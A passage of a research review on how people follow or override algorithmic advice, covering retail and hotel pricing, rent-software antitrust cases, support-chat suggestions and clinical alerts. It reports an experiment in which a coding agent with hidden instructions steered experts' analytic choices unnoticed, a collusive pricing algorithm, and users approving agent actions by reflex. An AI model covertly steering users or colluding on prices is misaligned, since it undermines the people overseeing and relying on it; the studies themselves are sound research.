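The best reply is that people's ability to oversee a tool varies. Allegheny County's call workers, for example, did not simply follow scores that were too low. *How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish system, found that policy, organization, professional standards and technology all affected how well caseworkers oversaw it. A law can change some of these conditions, perhaps by requiring enough time per case or by protecting staff who disagree. A person with real power to override the tool may be an applicant's only chance to have someone consider facts it leaves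 out.

This reply weakens Green's claim about human ability, but not the proposal. If oversight works in some places and fails in others, that is a reason to ask for evidence before relying on it. The Allegheny workers show that oversight can work, but most of the mid-Atlantic bail judges had just as much freedom to override their tool and did worse than it did.

ICE's experience supports Green more directly. Officers could disagree with its tool and record their reasons, and a supervisor reviewed every case, which is much of what an oversight rule would require. These safeguards did not stop the June 2017 change from halving the release rate, because the problem was a policy set above the officers, not an error in a single case that they might have caught. Under Green's proposal, ICE would at least have had to defend that policy in public before writing it into the software.

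## Managers and recommended prices in fashion, hotels and rental housing

Companies use price recommendations mainly to raise revenue. *Clearance Pricing Optimization for a Fast-Fashion Retailer* (Caro and Gallien, 2011) describes a system at the Spanish fashion retailer Zara that forecasts demand for unsold clothes and calculates the clearance prices that would bring in the most revenue. Zara tested the system in its Belgian and Irish stores in 2008, and clearance revenue rose by almost 6 percent. But when the company extended it to other countries, managers often ignored the recommendations.

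### Clearance prices at Zara

During Zara's end-of-season sales, one manager in each country decides on markdowns, usually every week. The manager sets prices for whole categories of similar clothes, such as all the basic tops that cost the same, and can lower a price but never raise it. For each category, the system displayed a recommended price and a revenue forecast. Managers in countries where Zara owned the stores had to use the system but could override its recommendations, while franchise managers did not have to use it.

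Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, studied how managers in 56 countries responded during the winter 2010 sales.

| Manager's decision | Zara's own stores | Franchises |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the recommended price | 61.0% | 46.4% |
| Set a lower price | 22.6% | 38.5% |
| Set a higher price | 16.4% | 15.1% |

The top row shows agreement rates, but nobody recorded which prices managers would have chosen without the system. In at least half of cases, the system recommended no markdown that week, so a manager who never looked at it would have matched some of its recommendations by leaving prices unchanged.

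Managers most often deviated by cutting prices that the system would have kept, which fits their earlier practice. Their old weekly report showed how long the remaining stock would last at the current rate of sales, and they usually cut the price if the stock would last beyond the end of the sale period. This clears the stock but can reduce revenue. For example, a shop takes in €3,200 if it sells 80 of its 100 coats at €40, but €3,000 if it cuts the price to €30 and sells them all.

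Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca found that managers were still following the old rule. For each additional week that the stock would last, they were about 1 percentage point more likely to deviate from the recommended price. Managers also used to merge categories so that they had fewer prices to set. In Zara's own stores, each additional category in a product group raised the chance of deviating by 2.6 points. In franchises it lowered the chance by 1.5 points, perhaps because those managers were more willing to leave complicated cases to the system.

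Zara paid managers in proportion to the revenue they generated, so they had no obvious reason to prefer empty shelves. But some may have known things the forecast missed, such as a local trend. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca acknowledge that they can't prove from their data which habit of mind caused the deviations, and they don't estimate how much revenue the deviations cost. The best evidence that following the system helped is still the 2008 pilot.

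### Changing the screen

Zara tried to increase adherence by changing what managers saw. The original screen had copied the old reports, so stock and sales figures were prominent. In summer 2011 the company added a revenue measure, clearance revenue divided by the value of the initial stock at regular prices, but this had no clear effect. A year later it added the manager's own figure for the same week of the previous year, which made the measure easier to interpret. Adherence in franchises then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to Zara's own stores.

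The franchise managers who had followed the system least increased their adherence by 15 points, while those who had followed it most reduced theirs by almost 5. Some of this may reflect unusually high and low figures drifting back toward the average, but that can't explain why the average rose. The comparison with Zara's own stores is imperfect because their managers also saw the new screens and had helped design them. If the screens raised adherence in Zara's own stores too, the true effect on franchises was larger than 9.5 points.

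Revenue relative to the value of the stock was higher in winter 2013 than in winter 2010. Managers also followed recommended prices more often, but much else could have changed in three years. Even in winter 2013, they kept fewer than 70 percent of recommended prices on average.

Kesavan and Kushwaha tested overrides more directly in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, measuring how profit changed when a car parts retailer let its merchants override a data-driven tool. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca list this among the studies that link deviations to worse outcomes. The other research they review is mixed. One study found that deviations helped only when they were small, and another only when they were large. In several other cases, developers improved an algorithm after learning why people deviated from it, so even overrides that lose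 money can be useful if someone studies them.

### Hotel managers who rarely change prices

Unlike Zara's managers, who cut prices too readily, hotel managers may be too slow to change them. Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023), in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied nine hotels in Europe that bought price recommendations from the same company. Most were family businesses with about 50 rooms, and their managers spent a small part of the week on pricing. The algorithm recommended a price for each type of room on each arrival date and revised it about once a week, but managers changed the price about once a month.

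When managers changed a price that had previously matched the recommendation, they copied the new recommendation exactly 84 percent of the time. Across all the data, the figure was 67 percent. When the recommended price had moved by more than 10 percent, managers changed the price on only about one day in seven, but 95 percent of those changes copied the recommendation. The acceptance rate for these large moves is therefore 95 percent if one counts only price changes and about 14 percent if one counts every day the recommendation was available.

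Garcia and colleagues argue that a company advising such managers has a reason to exaggerate the price changes it recommends. Suppose a room costs €100 and the best price, given the algorithm's information, is €110. The manager might not bother to log in for a €10 change, so the company recommends €112. In their model, the loss from a wrong price grows with the square of the error, so a price €2 too high loses only 4 percent as much as one €10 too low.

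Managers in the model know that the company exaggerates, so they interpret €112 as €110. If the company recommended €110 without exaggerating, they would interpret it as about €108 and be less likely to act on it, so the company can't easily stop exaggerating. But copying a recommendation takes one click and entering a different price takes more work, so a manager who acts will often accept the exaggerated price.

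The evidence for exaggeration is indirect, because Garcia and colleagues had no access to the algorithm. They inferred it partly from prices that managers entered themselves, which moved by only 0.72 percent for every 1 percent change in the recommendation. After accounting for when managers chose to enter their own prices, they estimated that the company exaggerated changes by about 20 percent. However, people in laboratory experiments also tend to move only part of the way toward advice, even when the advice is honest.

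Garcia and colleagues used simulations to compare different ways of setting hotel prices with never changing them. Managers who received recommendations avoided only 1 to 3 percent of the losses from wrong prices, before counting their own effort. Letting the algorithm set every price would have avoided 4 to 36 percent, depending on the hotel, mostly because prices would have changed more often. Managers had valuable information that the algorithm lacked, but they seldom used it because doing so took too much effort. These results depend on the model's estimate of the best price, which nobody could observe.

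### Advice to competing firms

Garcia and colleagues chose hotels that were not next to another client of the same company, partly to reduce concerns about collusion. When neighboring hotels get recommendations from the same company, how much one hotel gains by following them depends on whether the others do too. A hotel that raises its price alone may lose guests to a cheaper rival, but it will lose fewer if the rival follows a similar recommendation.

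In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) tested how overrides affect this kind of coordination. Their 300 participants acted as firms in two-firm markets, where the cheaper firm got all the customers and customers would pay no more than 4. One group set prices without help. A second could hand over all pricing to an algorithm, and a third could get its recommendations and override them.

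The algorithm had learned to collude. It charged or recommended 4 as long as both firms had charged 4 in the previous round. The algorithm switched to 1 if either firm undercut the other, and returned to 4 only after both had charged 1. Firms always charged 4 when both handed over pricing completely, but the market price averaged only about 2.5 when both received recommendations they could override.

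Participants followed recommendations to charge 4 between 50 and 79 percent of the time, depending on the stage of the experiment. They also often rejected recommendations to lower the price to 1, which delayed the return to 4. This partial uptake of a tool for collusion made competition stronger. By the last of five games, the average price was about 2.2 in the group that could override recommendations, compared with 3.1 in the group without an algorithm.

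This result may not carry over to actual markets. The participants were not professional price setters, and the algorithm's punishments were unusually easy to trigger.

### RealPage and rents

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In 2024 the Justice Department sued it for harming competition between them. According to the complaint, published in the Federal Register (2025), two of its products, AIRM and YieldStar, used private data from competing landlords, including future occupancy, to recommend prices for floor plans and individual apartments. A third product, LRO, relied mainly on landlords to enter information about their competitors.

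The complaint also accused RealPage of making recommendations easy to accept and slow to decline, and of pressing clients to turn on "auto-accept", a setting that can put a recommended rent into effect without anyone approving it. Zara also tried to get managers to follow recommendations more often, but only managers within its own brand. The same effort is more troubling when the clients are competitors who should be trying to undercut each other.

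The Justice Department quoted a RealPage executive who told a landlord that competitors' data might support a $50 increase instead of a $10 one. How much such advice raises rents depends on how often landlords follow it. If a landlord would otherwise have chosen the $10 increase and accepts the $50 one half the time, the advice adds $20 to the average increase. Even a rejected recommendation could affect the rent if the landlord uses it as a starting point for negotiation.

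The prosecutors also cited a landlord who began raising rents within a week of adopting the software and had raised them by more than 25 percent within 11 months, ProPublica reports. One landlord's experience doesn't show how much rents would have risen without the software. RealPage's lawyer told ProPublica that the company believes its use of data has led to lower rents and fewer vacancies. RealPage also says its software recommends rent decreases as well as increases and never recommends keeping apartments empty, according to Courthouse News.

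Both sides' accounts are compatible with higher rents in a strong market. If the software helps each landlord respond faster to demand, it will raise rents when apartments are scarce and lower them when many are empty, whereas if it weakens competition, it will keep rents higher than they would otherwise be in both situations. Calder-Wang and Kim (2024) examine which explanation is right for rental housing. Normann and colleagues cite their paper among studies showing that algorithmic pricing can raise prices or support coordination, but point out that most such research assumes firms adopt algorithms automatically.

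RealPage and the government proposed a settlement on November 24, 2025. According to the Justice Department, the company agreed to remove or redesign features that limited price decreases or aligned prices between competing users, stop surveying landlords for sensitive information, and accept a court-appointed monitor. It could train its models on private data only if the data were at least 12 months old, according to Baker McKenzie's *Department of Justice Reaches Proposed Settlement with RealPage*. The settlement included no fine or finding of wrongdoing and needed court approval.

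CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent Software* adds that RealPage would have to leave auto-accept off unless users turn it on themselves. This may reduce unthinking acceptance, but the limits on data go further by changing what the software can recommend. Even landlords who follow every recommendation would no longer be acting on their rivals' current private data. The settlement did not end separate lawsuits by state attorneys general and tenants.

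### The Las Vegas hotels case

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat price-fixing agreements between competitors as illegal whatever their effects. They judge many other restraints under the "rule of reason", which requires examining in detail whether the conduct harmed competition. Hotels or landlords that buy the same software usually contract with its supplier and not with each other, so it is unclear how the law applies to them.

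*Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (FindLaw), decided in August 2025, was the first federal appeals court ruling on pricing software. Hotel guests had sued several operators on the Las Vegas Strip and Cendyn, which supplied their pricing software. The guests first argued that the hotels had agreed among themselves to use the software and follow its recommendations. A lower court found too little evidence of this in their complaint, and they dropped the argument on appeal. They relied instead on a second claim, that the hotels' separate contracts with Cendyn had together raised room prices.

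The guests had some evidence that the recommendations influenced prices. They said Cendyn had advertised that hotels accepted 90 percent of them. The software had an "autopilot" setting that entered prices automatically, and employees needed special permission to override a recommendation. The guests also said that hotels had shifted from filling rooms to renting fewer of them at higher prices. They asked the court to apply the rule of reason, so that it would at least examine whether the contracts had harmed competition.

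The hotels' strongest argument was that each had made its own choice. They adopted the software at different times over about a decade, and Cendyn did not require them to follow its recommendations. The guests did not allege that the software used one hotel's confidential data to advise another. On this view, buying good pricing advice is part of competing, even if a rival buys it from the same company.

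The Ninth Circuit agreed with the hotels and upheld the dismissal because the contracts did not limit how hotels could set prices or remove their incentive to undercut rivals. The court compared Cendyn to a market research firm that tells several hotels what guests want. It accepted that hotels might often follow the recommendations out of trust or convenience, but said this did not make the contracts a restraint on pricing. European law on automated decisions, by contrast, can treat a credit score as a decision when lenders rely on it heavily.

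The 90 percent figure, like the 95 percent figure for Spain's VioGén, would be weak evidence of influence without knowing what the hotels would have charged without advice. But a much lower acceptance rate would not prove the software harmless, because a few accepted recommendations on the busiest nights could bring in a lot of money.

The Ninth Circuit said that competitors who agree to follow price recommendations can be guilty of price-fixing even if they are free to reject them. In an earlier case, it upheld the conviction of a car dealers' association over a price list that dealers had agreed to use as a starting point, though they could charge something else. US antitrust agencies go further, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025). They believe competitors can break the law by using a common algorithm for starting prices even if their final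 prices differ, and that signing up with the same supplier can amount to accepting an invitation to act together.

Under this ruling, courts could still reach a different result in cases like RealPage's. The judges noted that their analysis might have changed if the guests had alleged that Cendyn shared confidential information among hotels. Morrison Foerster's *Algorithmic Collusion Theories Check Out Time* (2025) reports that courts dismissed similar lawsuits over hotel software in 2024 and July 2025, particularly where plaintiffs had not alleged that the software used competitors' confidential data.

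The guests' supporters thought the ruling made such cases too hard to bring. In October 2025 the American Antitrust Institute, an advocacy group, urged the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider it (*AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel’s Algorithmic Collusion Opinion*, 2025). The institute objected to requiring plaintiffs to show a causal link between the software contracts and a restraint in the hotel market. The concern is that a shared adviser could produce much the same prices as an agreement without the hotels talking to each other. The judges worried that the guests' rule would let plaintiffs challenge almost any contract with a common supplier if prices later rose.

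The full court refused to rehear the case on December 11, 2025, according to Law360's *Gibson, et al. v. Cendyn Group, LLC, et al*. The guests then asked the Supreme Court whether contracts between competing firms and a common pricing supplier are "categorically exempt" from the rule of reason. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026) reports. The ruling therefore stands in the western states of the Ninth Circuit but doesn't bind courts elsewhere. State and local governments are passing laws on pricing software, according to Skadden's *Algorithmic Pricing Decisions Have Favored Defendants*.

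The Ninth Circuit did not decide what happens when a firm gives an outside company binding control over its prices. A landlord who turns on auto-accept and never reviews the results comes close to doing so in practice, even though the contract still lets them reject every recommendation.

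## Language model suggestions in customer support and data analysis

A price recommendation is a single number, which a manager either keeps or replaces. Large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text to generate new text, can suggest a reply to a customer or a whole approach to analyzing data. People can copy such a suggestion, reword it or absorb part of it without noticing, so its uptake is harder to measure than that of a price recommendation.

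### Suggested replies for support workers

In *Generative AI at Work* (2023; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 people who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. Most worked in the Philippines and helped small businesses in the United States. A chat lasted about 40 minutes, and workers spent most of that time diagnosing the problem.

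During each chat, the company's tool suggested what the worker might type next, sometimes with a link to technical documentation. Only the worker saw the suggestions and could use, edit or ignore them. The tool ran on GPT-3, an early language model, which the tool's supplier had trained further on past chats, giving extra weight to those of the best workers. The tool made no suggestions on topics for which it had too little training data.

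The company introduced the tool mainly between the fall of 2020 and early 2021. Workers first had to attend a three-hour training session, and only two people ran these sessions, so members of the same team got access at different times. On average, 5 percent of a team had the tool in October 2020 and 70 percent had it in January 2021. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore compare changes in output between workers who got the tool and those without it over the same months. The tool was used by 1,636 workers in 1.2 million chats.

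Workers resolved 15 percent more problems per hour with the tool, up from about two. A cruder comparison gives 24 percent, partly because workers who got the tool were already more productive than the rest. Chats became almost four minutes shorter, and workers handled more of them at once. The share of problems they resolved and their customers' satisfaction barely changed. The company also ran a small randomized pilot, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on its control group, so they compared the pilot's users with everyone else who lacked the tool. They found similar gains.

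With the tool, the least skilled fifth of workers resolved 36 percent more problems per hour. The most skilled fifth did not improve significantly by this measure, and became slightly worse at resolving problems and satisfying customers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the tool spread the best workers' methods to everyone else. The best workers already used these methods, so they had little to learn, and the ready-made replies may have distracted them or led them to put in less effort.

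Workers seem to notice more improvement in speed than in quality. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a survey at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba in which 77 percent of customer service workers agreed that AI suggestions made them faster, and about two thirds agreed that the suggestions improved the quality of their service.

### Who followed the suggestions, and who gained

Workers at the software company followed 38 percent of the suggestions they received. The middle half of individual workers' monthly rates ranged from 23 to 50 percent.

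These figures are closer to agreement rates than to switch rates. The supplier counted a suggestion as followed if the worker copied it or typed something very similar, even if the worker would have written the same thing anyway. This must have happened fairly often with the best workers, since the model had learned from their chats. The supplier did not count workers who put a suggestion's idea in their own words. The 38 percent could therefore overstate or understate the tool's influence.

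Adherence rose over time, mainly among the workers who had been most reluctant. The third of workers who followed suggestions least began at under 20 percent and increased their rate by more than half by the fifth month. The third who followed them most stayed at just over 50 percent. Workers with more than a year in the job began at 30 percent, compared with 37 percent for those with less than three months, but caught up within five months. The most skilled workers increased their adherence as quickly as everyone else, though they gained less from the tool and the quality of their chats fell slightly.

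Productivity rose more among workers who followed more suggestions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues divided workers into five groups by how closely they followed the tool's suggestions in their first month using it. Productivity rose by about 10 percent in the lowest group and nearly 25 percent in the highest.

The workers chose how much to follow the suggestions, so these results do not show that the lowest group could have gained 25 percent by following more of them. Those in the highest group may have been improving faster for other reasons, or may have followed more because the suggestions suited their work better. A worker with unusual customers, for example, has good reason to follow fewer suggestions than one who mostly gets questions the tool handles well. The highest group may also have contained more of the newer workers, who followed more at first and gained most from the tool.

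Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that workers who at first followed few suggestions later followed more, which they would not have done if following few had suited them. This is some evidence that they came to find the suggestions useful. But the best workers also began to follow more suggestions, without much benefit, so people evidently have other reasons for following them, such as saving effort. To measure the benefit of following suggestions, a company would have to encourage a random selection of workers to follow more of them.

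The tool's effect also depended on how common the problem was. For the most common questions, about payroll and account access, the tool shortened chats by about 10 percent. The largest reduction, 14 percent, was for moderately rare problems. Workers had less experience with these, but the model still had enough examples to learn from.

### What happened during outages

Technical faults sometimes stopped the suggestions for minutes or hours. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used these outages to check whether workers had learned from the tool or had only come to depend on it. In Wang and Baiocchi's terms, they were looking for a skilling effect.

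When outages took the tool away, workers' chats were still about 15 to 25 percent shorter than before they first got it. Workers seemed to have learned gradually. They were not much faster than before in outages one month after they got the tool, but they were clearly faster in outages after three months. Those who had followed many suggestions from the start improved quickly, while those who had often not followed them were no faster during outages than before they had the tool.

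Outages were rare, so these estimates are rough. For instance, chat times fell by 10 to 15 percent when the tool was working but, oddly, by more during outages, perhaps because customers brought different problems at those times. The data on individual chats also don't show whether the worker solved the problem, so the outages are better evidence about speed than about skill. The comparison between high and low adherence has the same weakness as before, since people who readily follow suggestions may be quicker learners anyway.

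If workers did learn from the tool, part of the rise in adherence may reflect that learning rather than deference. A worker who has picked up the tool's way of writing will match its suggestions more often, even without looking at them. Adherence would then rise while the tool's influence on each reply fell.

Following the suggestions could also make the model worse later on. The supplier keeps training it on the best workers' chats, and if those workers increasingly accept its suggestions, their chats will contain fewer new solutions for it to learn from. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for such a decline during the study and found none.

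### An AI agent with a hidden preference

The support workers could tell when they were being given a suggestion. This is harder when an AI agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps, does most of the work and gives advice along the way. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that the agent writes the code and does the calculations, while the expert makes the decisions that matter. Anthropic is the AI company that makes Claude Code, a widely used coding agent.

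In the experiment behind that summary, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin (*Who's Aligned to Whom*) asked 50 people experienced in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, to analyze data with Claude Code. They had to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand or end an advisory service for its members. The board would expand the service if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4 percent, but had not said how to measure productivity. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the decisions participants faced, each with two defensible options.

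| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield relative to operating costs |
| Method | Compare changes over time (difference-in-differences) | Compare levels, adjusting for differences between farms |
| Farms covered | Farms enrolled in the service | The full membership |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms that produce more count for more |
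| Recommendation | Roll out | Discontinue |

These choices can determine the answer. Suppose the service raises output by 5 percent on 80 small farms and by 1 percent on 20 large ones, and each large farm produces 16 times as much as a small one. The average effect is 4.2 percent if every farm counts equally, but 1.8 percent if each farm counts in proportion to its output. Both calculations are correct, but only the first figure would satisfy the board.

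In the experiment described in KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a coin flip determined which option the agent would favor for each participant and decision. Participants didn't know this. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for its option, not to falsify anything, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if the agent had no influence. Because the agent's preference was assigned at random, this agreement rate is much better evidence of the agent's influence than the 95 percent for VioGén or the 90 percent for the Las Vegas hotels. Participants were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favored it than when it favored the alternative. If nobody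 deliberately went against the agent, its preference determined 72 percent of the choices. The other 28 percent would have been the same either way, and half of those matched the agent's preference by chance, bringing total agreement to 86 percent.

If participants would otherwise have made definite choices, the agent changed about 36 percent of the decisions. That is half of the 72 percent, because half the time the coin would have landed on the option the participant would have chosen anyway. The same kind of estimate in *More Isn't Always Better* was between 10 and 16 percent.

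KIberblick reports that the agent stated its preference before participants had taken a position in 77 percent of decisions. In 39 percent, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. When they had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60 percent of the time. The 60 percent figure rests on at most a few dozen of the 200 decisions, but the effect is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it.

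### The final recommendation

A fifth coin flip decided whether the agent favored rolling out the service or discontinuing it, and this preference had a smaller effect. Participants were 17 percentage points more likely to make a recommendation when the agent favored it, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 7 times in 100. The agent's preference also didn't significantly increase recommendations that contradicted participants' own estimates.

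But by then the agent had already shaped those estimates. Herdagdelen and colleagues could correctly predict 82 percent of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue just from the options the agent had favored on the four earlier decisions, compared with 61 percent from always guessing the more common answer. They had not planned this analysis, so it needs repeating, but the result makes sense. A participant who accepts the agent's choice of measure, method and weighting, and then applies the board's threshold honestly, doesn't need further persuasion. Although participants formally made the recommendation, the earlier steps did much to determine it.

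When Herdagdelen and colleagues asked participants to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. These answers aren't necessarily mistaken, because people usually justify a choice by giving their reasons without saying where they heard them, and an argument supplied by a machine can convince someone. The researchers leave open whether participants were persuaded or just went along. In either case, a supervisor reading the explanations would not have learned how much the agent had contributed.

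It is also hard to call this automation bias, because both options were defensible. The problem appears when many analysts use the same agent. In a separate check, an agent with no assigned preference chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs. Ten analysts working alone might have reached different conclusions and shown how much their results depended on their methods. If all ten follow the agent's advice, their results will probably agree, and a reader could mistake that agreement for independent confirmation.

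### How far the result extends

Herdagdelen and colleagues told the agent to argue for one side, but in ordinary use it might present both. They used only one task, with synthetic data, and the participants knew the methods but not the subject. The participants therefore had little knowledge of their own with which to resist the agent, whereas an agricultural economist might have had firm views on how to measure a farm's productivity. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. This hardly matters for an effect as large as 72 points, but it is another reason to be cautious about the weaker results.

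Participants' experience and self-rated expertise did not reliably protect them, according to a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). But with only 50 people, the study could have missed a moderate difference. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) found a difference by expertise in a smaller study, in which 20 professionals used an agent for a data science test that a large company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's work, even if that meant finishing less. The two results are compatible, because checking for errors would not have helped much in the farming task, where both options were valid.

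The agent may also have prevented serious mistakes. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026) reports that another 11 analysts chose to do the farming task without AI. According to IT之家, 55 percent of their analyses had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 percent of those done with the agent, and their median time was 90 minutes, compared with 65 with the agent. These analysts were few and had chosen to work alone, so the agent may not account for the whole difference. Still, the difference is large, and refusing the agent's help to keep one's judgment independent could do more harm than good.

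Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could present the best case for each option or ask for the user's view before giving their own. The experiment did not test either idea.

### Explanations for people who screen proposals

Advice may be more persuasive when it comes with reasons. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 228 evaluators who screened 48 proposals for new ventures and products. Some worked alone, some saw a language model's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with a written explanation.

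Across 3,002 decisions, explanations made evaluators rely more on the AI's recommendations but did not strengthen their own judgment. Lane and colleagues attribute this to the mental load of screening many proposals quickly. A plausible explanation gives a busy evaluator a reason to accept the advice without further thought, although it is meant to help them check it.

*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reported that evaluators rejected more proposals when they had AI help, especially on subjective criteria. The AI's explanations influenced subjective assessments at every level of expertise.

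The effect on accuracy is harder to judge because nobody can immediately check whether an early-stage idea deserved to pass. Lane and colleagues found signs that explanations led evaluators to reject more unconventional proposals with high potential. If so, the additional agreement was harmful where a human evaluator might have been most useful. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, by contrast, additional agreement improved people's scores because the AI was usually right.

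### When users stop approving each step

People who use coding agents regularly also tend to stop reviewing each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code's default settings required users to approve every action, but users could let it run without asking. New users did this in about 20 percent of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, and the share rose steadily with experience.

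Growing trust probably explains some of this, but Anthropic points out that users may also just be changing a default that never suited them. People who find the agent unreliable may stop using it, which would leave a larger share of trusting users among the experienced ones.

Experienced users still exercise some oversight. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* says they interrupt the agent more often than new users do, though The Decoder describes the increase as small. But interrupting is a different kind of control from accepting or rejecting recommendations, because with automatic approval the agent acts unless the user steps in.

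Vidmar (2026), in the newsletter *The AI Architect*, writes that users had granted 93 percent of the agent's permission requests, and that Anthropic later removed step-by-step approval because users had come to grant it by reflex. A careful user would also have approved harmless actions, so the 93 percent alone doesn't show that approval was useless. Its usefulness depends on whether the 7 percent that users refused included the actions that would have done damage.

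## AI advice to health workers in Kenya and Nigeria

Clinics in Kenya and Nigeria have tested language models that read a health worker's notes during a visit and suggest corrections. Studies of these tools measured both process (what the health worker did or wrote down, such as whether the diagnosis and treatment in the notes look right to a doctor) and outcomes (what happened to the patient). The tools have improved process measures, sometimes substantially, but no study has yet shown that patients recovered better.

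### From a button to automatic alerts

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a year's internship but is not a doctor. In February 2024 Penda added a button called AI Consult to its electronic records. Officers could press it to get a language model's feedback on the visit so far.

Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, report that officers used the tool in 22 percent of 258,106 visits between February and the start of October 2024. The share rose from 4 to 47 percent over those eight months. Officers seemed to like the advice, since 99.5 percent of their ratings were positive, but they often skipped it when a case looked familiar. Any tool that gives advice only on request has this weakness, because an officer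 who has mistaken a serious illness for a common cold doesn't know that she needs help.

Officers who asked for advice didn't always act on it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that use of the button eventually reached about 60 percent of visits. It also describes an internal audit of 100 cases, in which Penda's reviewers gave 85 of the model's responses a 4 or 5 out of 5 and rated none as harmful. But officers had often ignored correct advice they could have used.

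In January 2025 Penda replaced the button with a version that runs automatically each time an officer finishes a section of the notes. A green check mark means no concerns, and a yellow bell means there is advice that the officer can open or ignore. A red alert interrupts the officer, who must acknowledge it but can then carry on without changing anything.

Penda first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. It also had to make the red alerts less sensitive, because gaps in the patient's history triggered them too often. Officers who see too many alerts start to ignore them, as hospitals have also found.

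### Errors in the notes, 2025

Between January 30 and April 18, 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the officers at each of 15 clinics. The tool also ran on the other officers' visits but displayed nothing, so Penda could see which alerts they would have received.

The study covered 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666, without knowing which officers had the tool. From March onward, officers with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. Diagnostic errors fell from about 35 to 29 percent of visits, and treatment errors from about 57 to 49 percent.

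The physicians often disagreed about whether a set of notes contained an error. That makes the estimates less precise, but there is no obvious reason it would favor one group. OpenAI, which makes the model behind AI Consult, funded the study, chose the physicians and took part in the analysis.

### What active deployment added

The alerts made little difference in the first month. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved, which it called the "left in red" rate. This rate began at 35 to 40 percent in both groups, although only one group could see the alerts.

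Penda's managers reviewed the alerts, found them generally sound, and decided to promote the tool more actively. At each clinic, a colleague who used it well explained its strengths and limits and coached the others. Training sessions covered real cases in which an officer had acted on a red alert and improved the patient's care. Penda also sent each officer their own left-in-red rate and their rank among colleagues, which surprised many of them. It recognized officers and clinics that used the tool well. Some officers had been writing their notes after the patient collected the medicine, so coaches asked them to write during the visit, while they could still change the plan.

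The left-in-red rate then fell to 20 percent among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40 percent among those without it. Most kinds of error also fell further than before.

| Kind of error | Reduction in February, before active deployment | Reduction in March and April, during it |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

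Korom and colleagues see this as evidence for active deployment. Active deployment probably helped, but the comparison can't show how much. The margins of error for diagnosis and treatment overlap between the two periods, so chance could explain part of the change. Penda also improved the software during February. The model had been responding too slowly to be useful in a live visit, and red alerts had not always appeared. Officers also had more practice by March.

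Officers also seem to have learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45 to 35 percent among officers who could see the alerts, but didn't fall among the others. The officers who saw alerts apparently needed less prompting over time, like the customer support workers whose chats stayed short during outages.

The left-in-red rate is an imperfect measure of uptake because an officer can clear an alert by writing more, without treating the patient differently. Notes did get longer with the tool, and the gap between the groups widened once active deployment began. But the alerts did pick out care that the physicians judged to be worse. The physicians found treatment errors in 68 percent of visits where the treatment alert stayed red and 34 percent of those where it ended green.

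None of this made a clear difference to how patients said they felt. When Penda phoned them eight days later, 3.8 percent of those whose officer had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the rest. That difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39 percent of patients answered. Some of the follow-up measures may also reflect satisfaction more than health. Patients given inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those given only appropriate ones, perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

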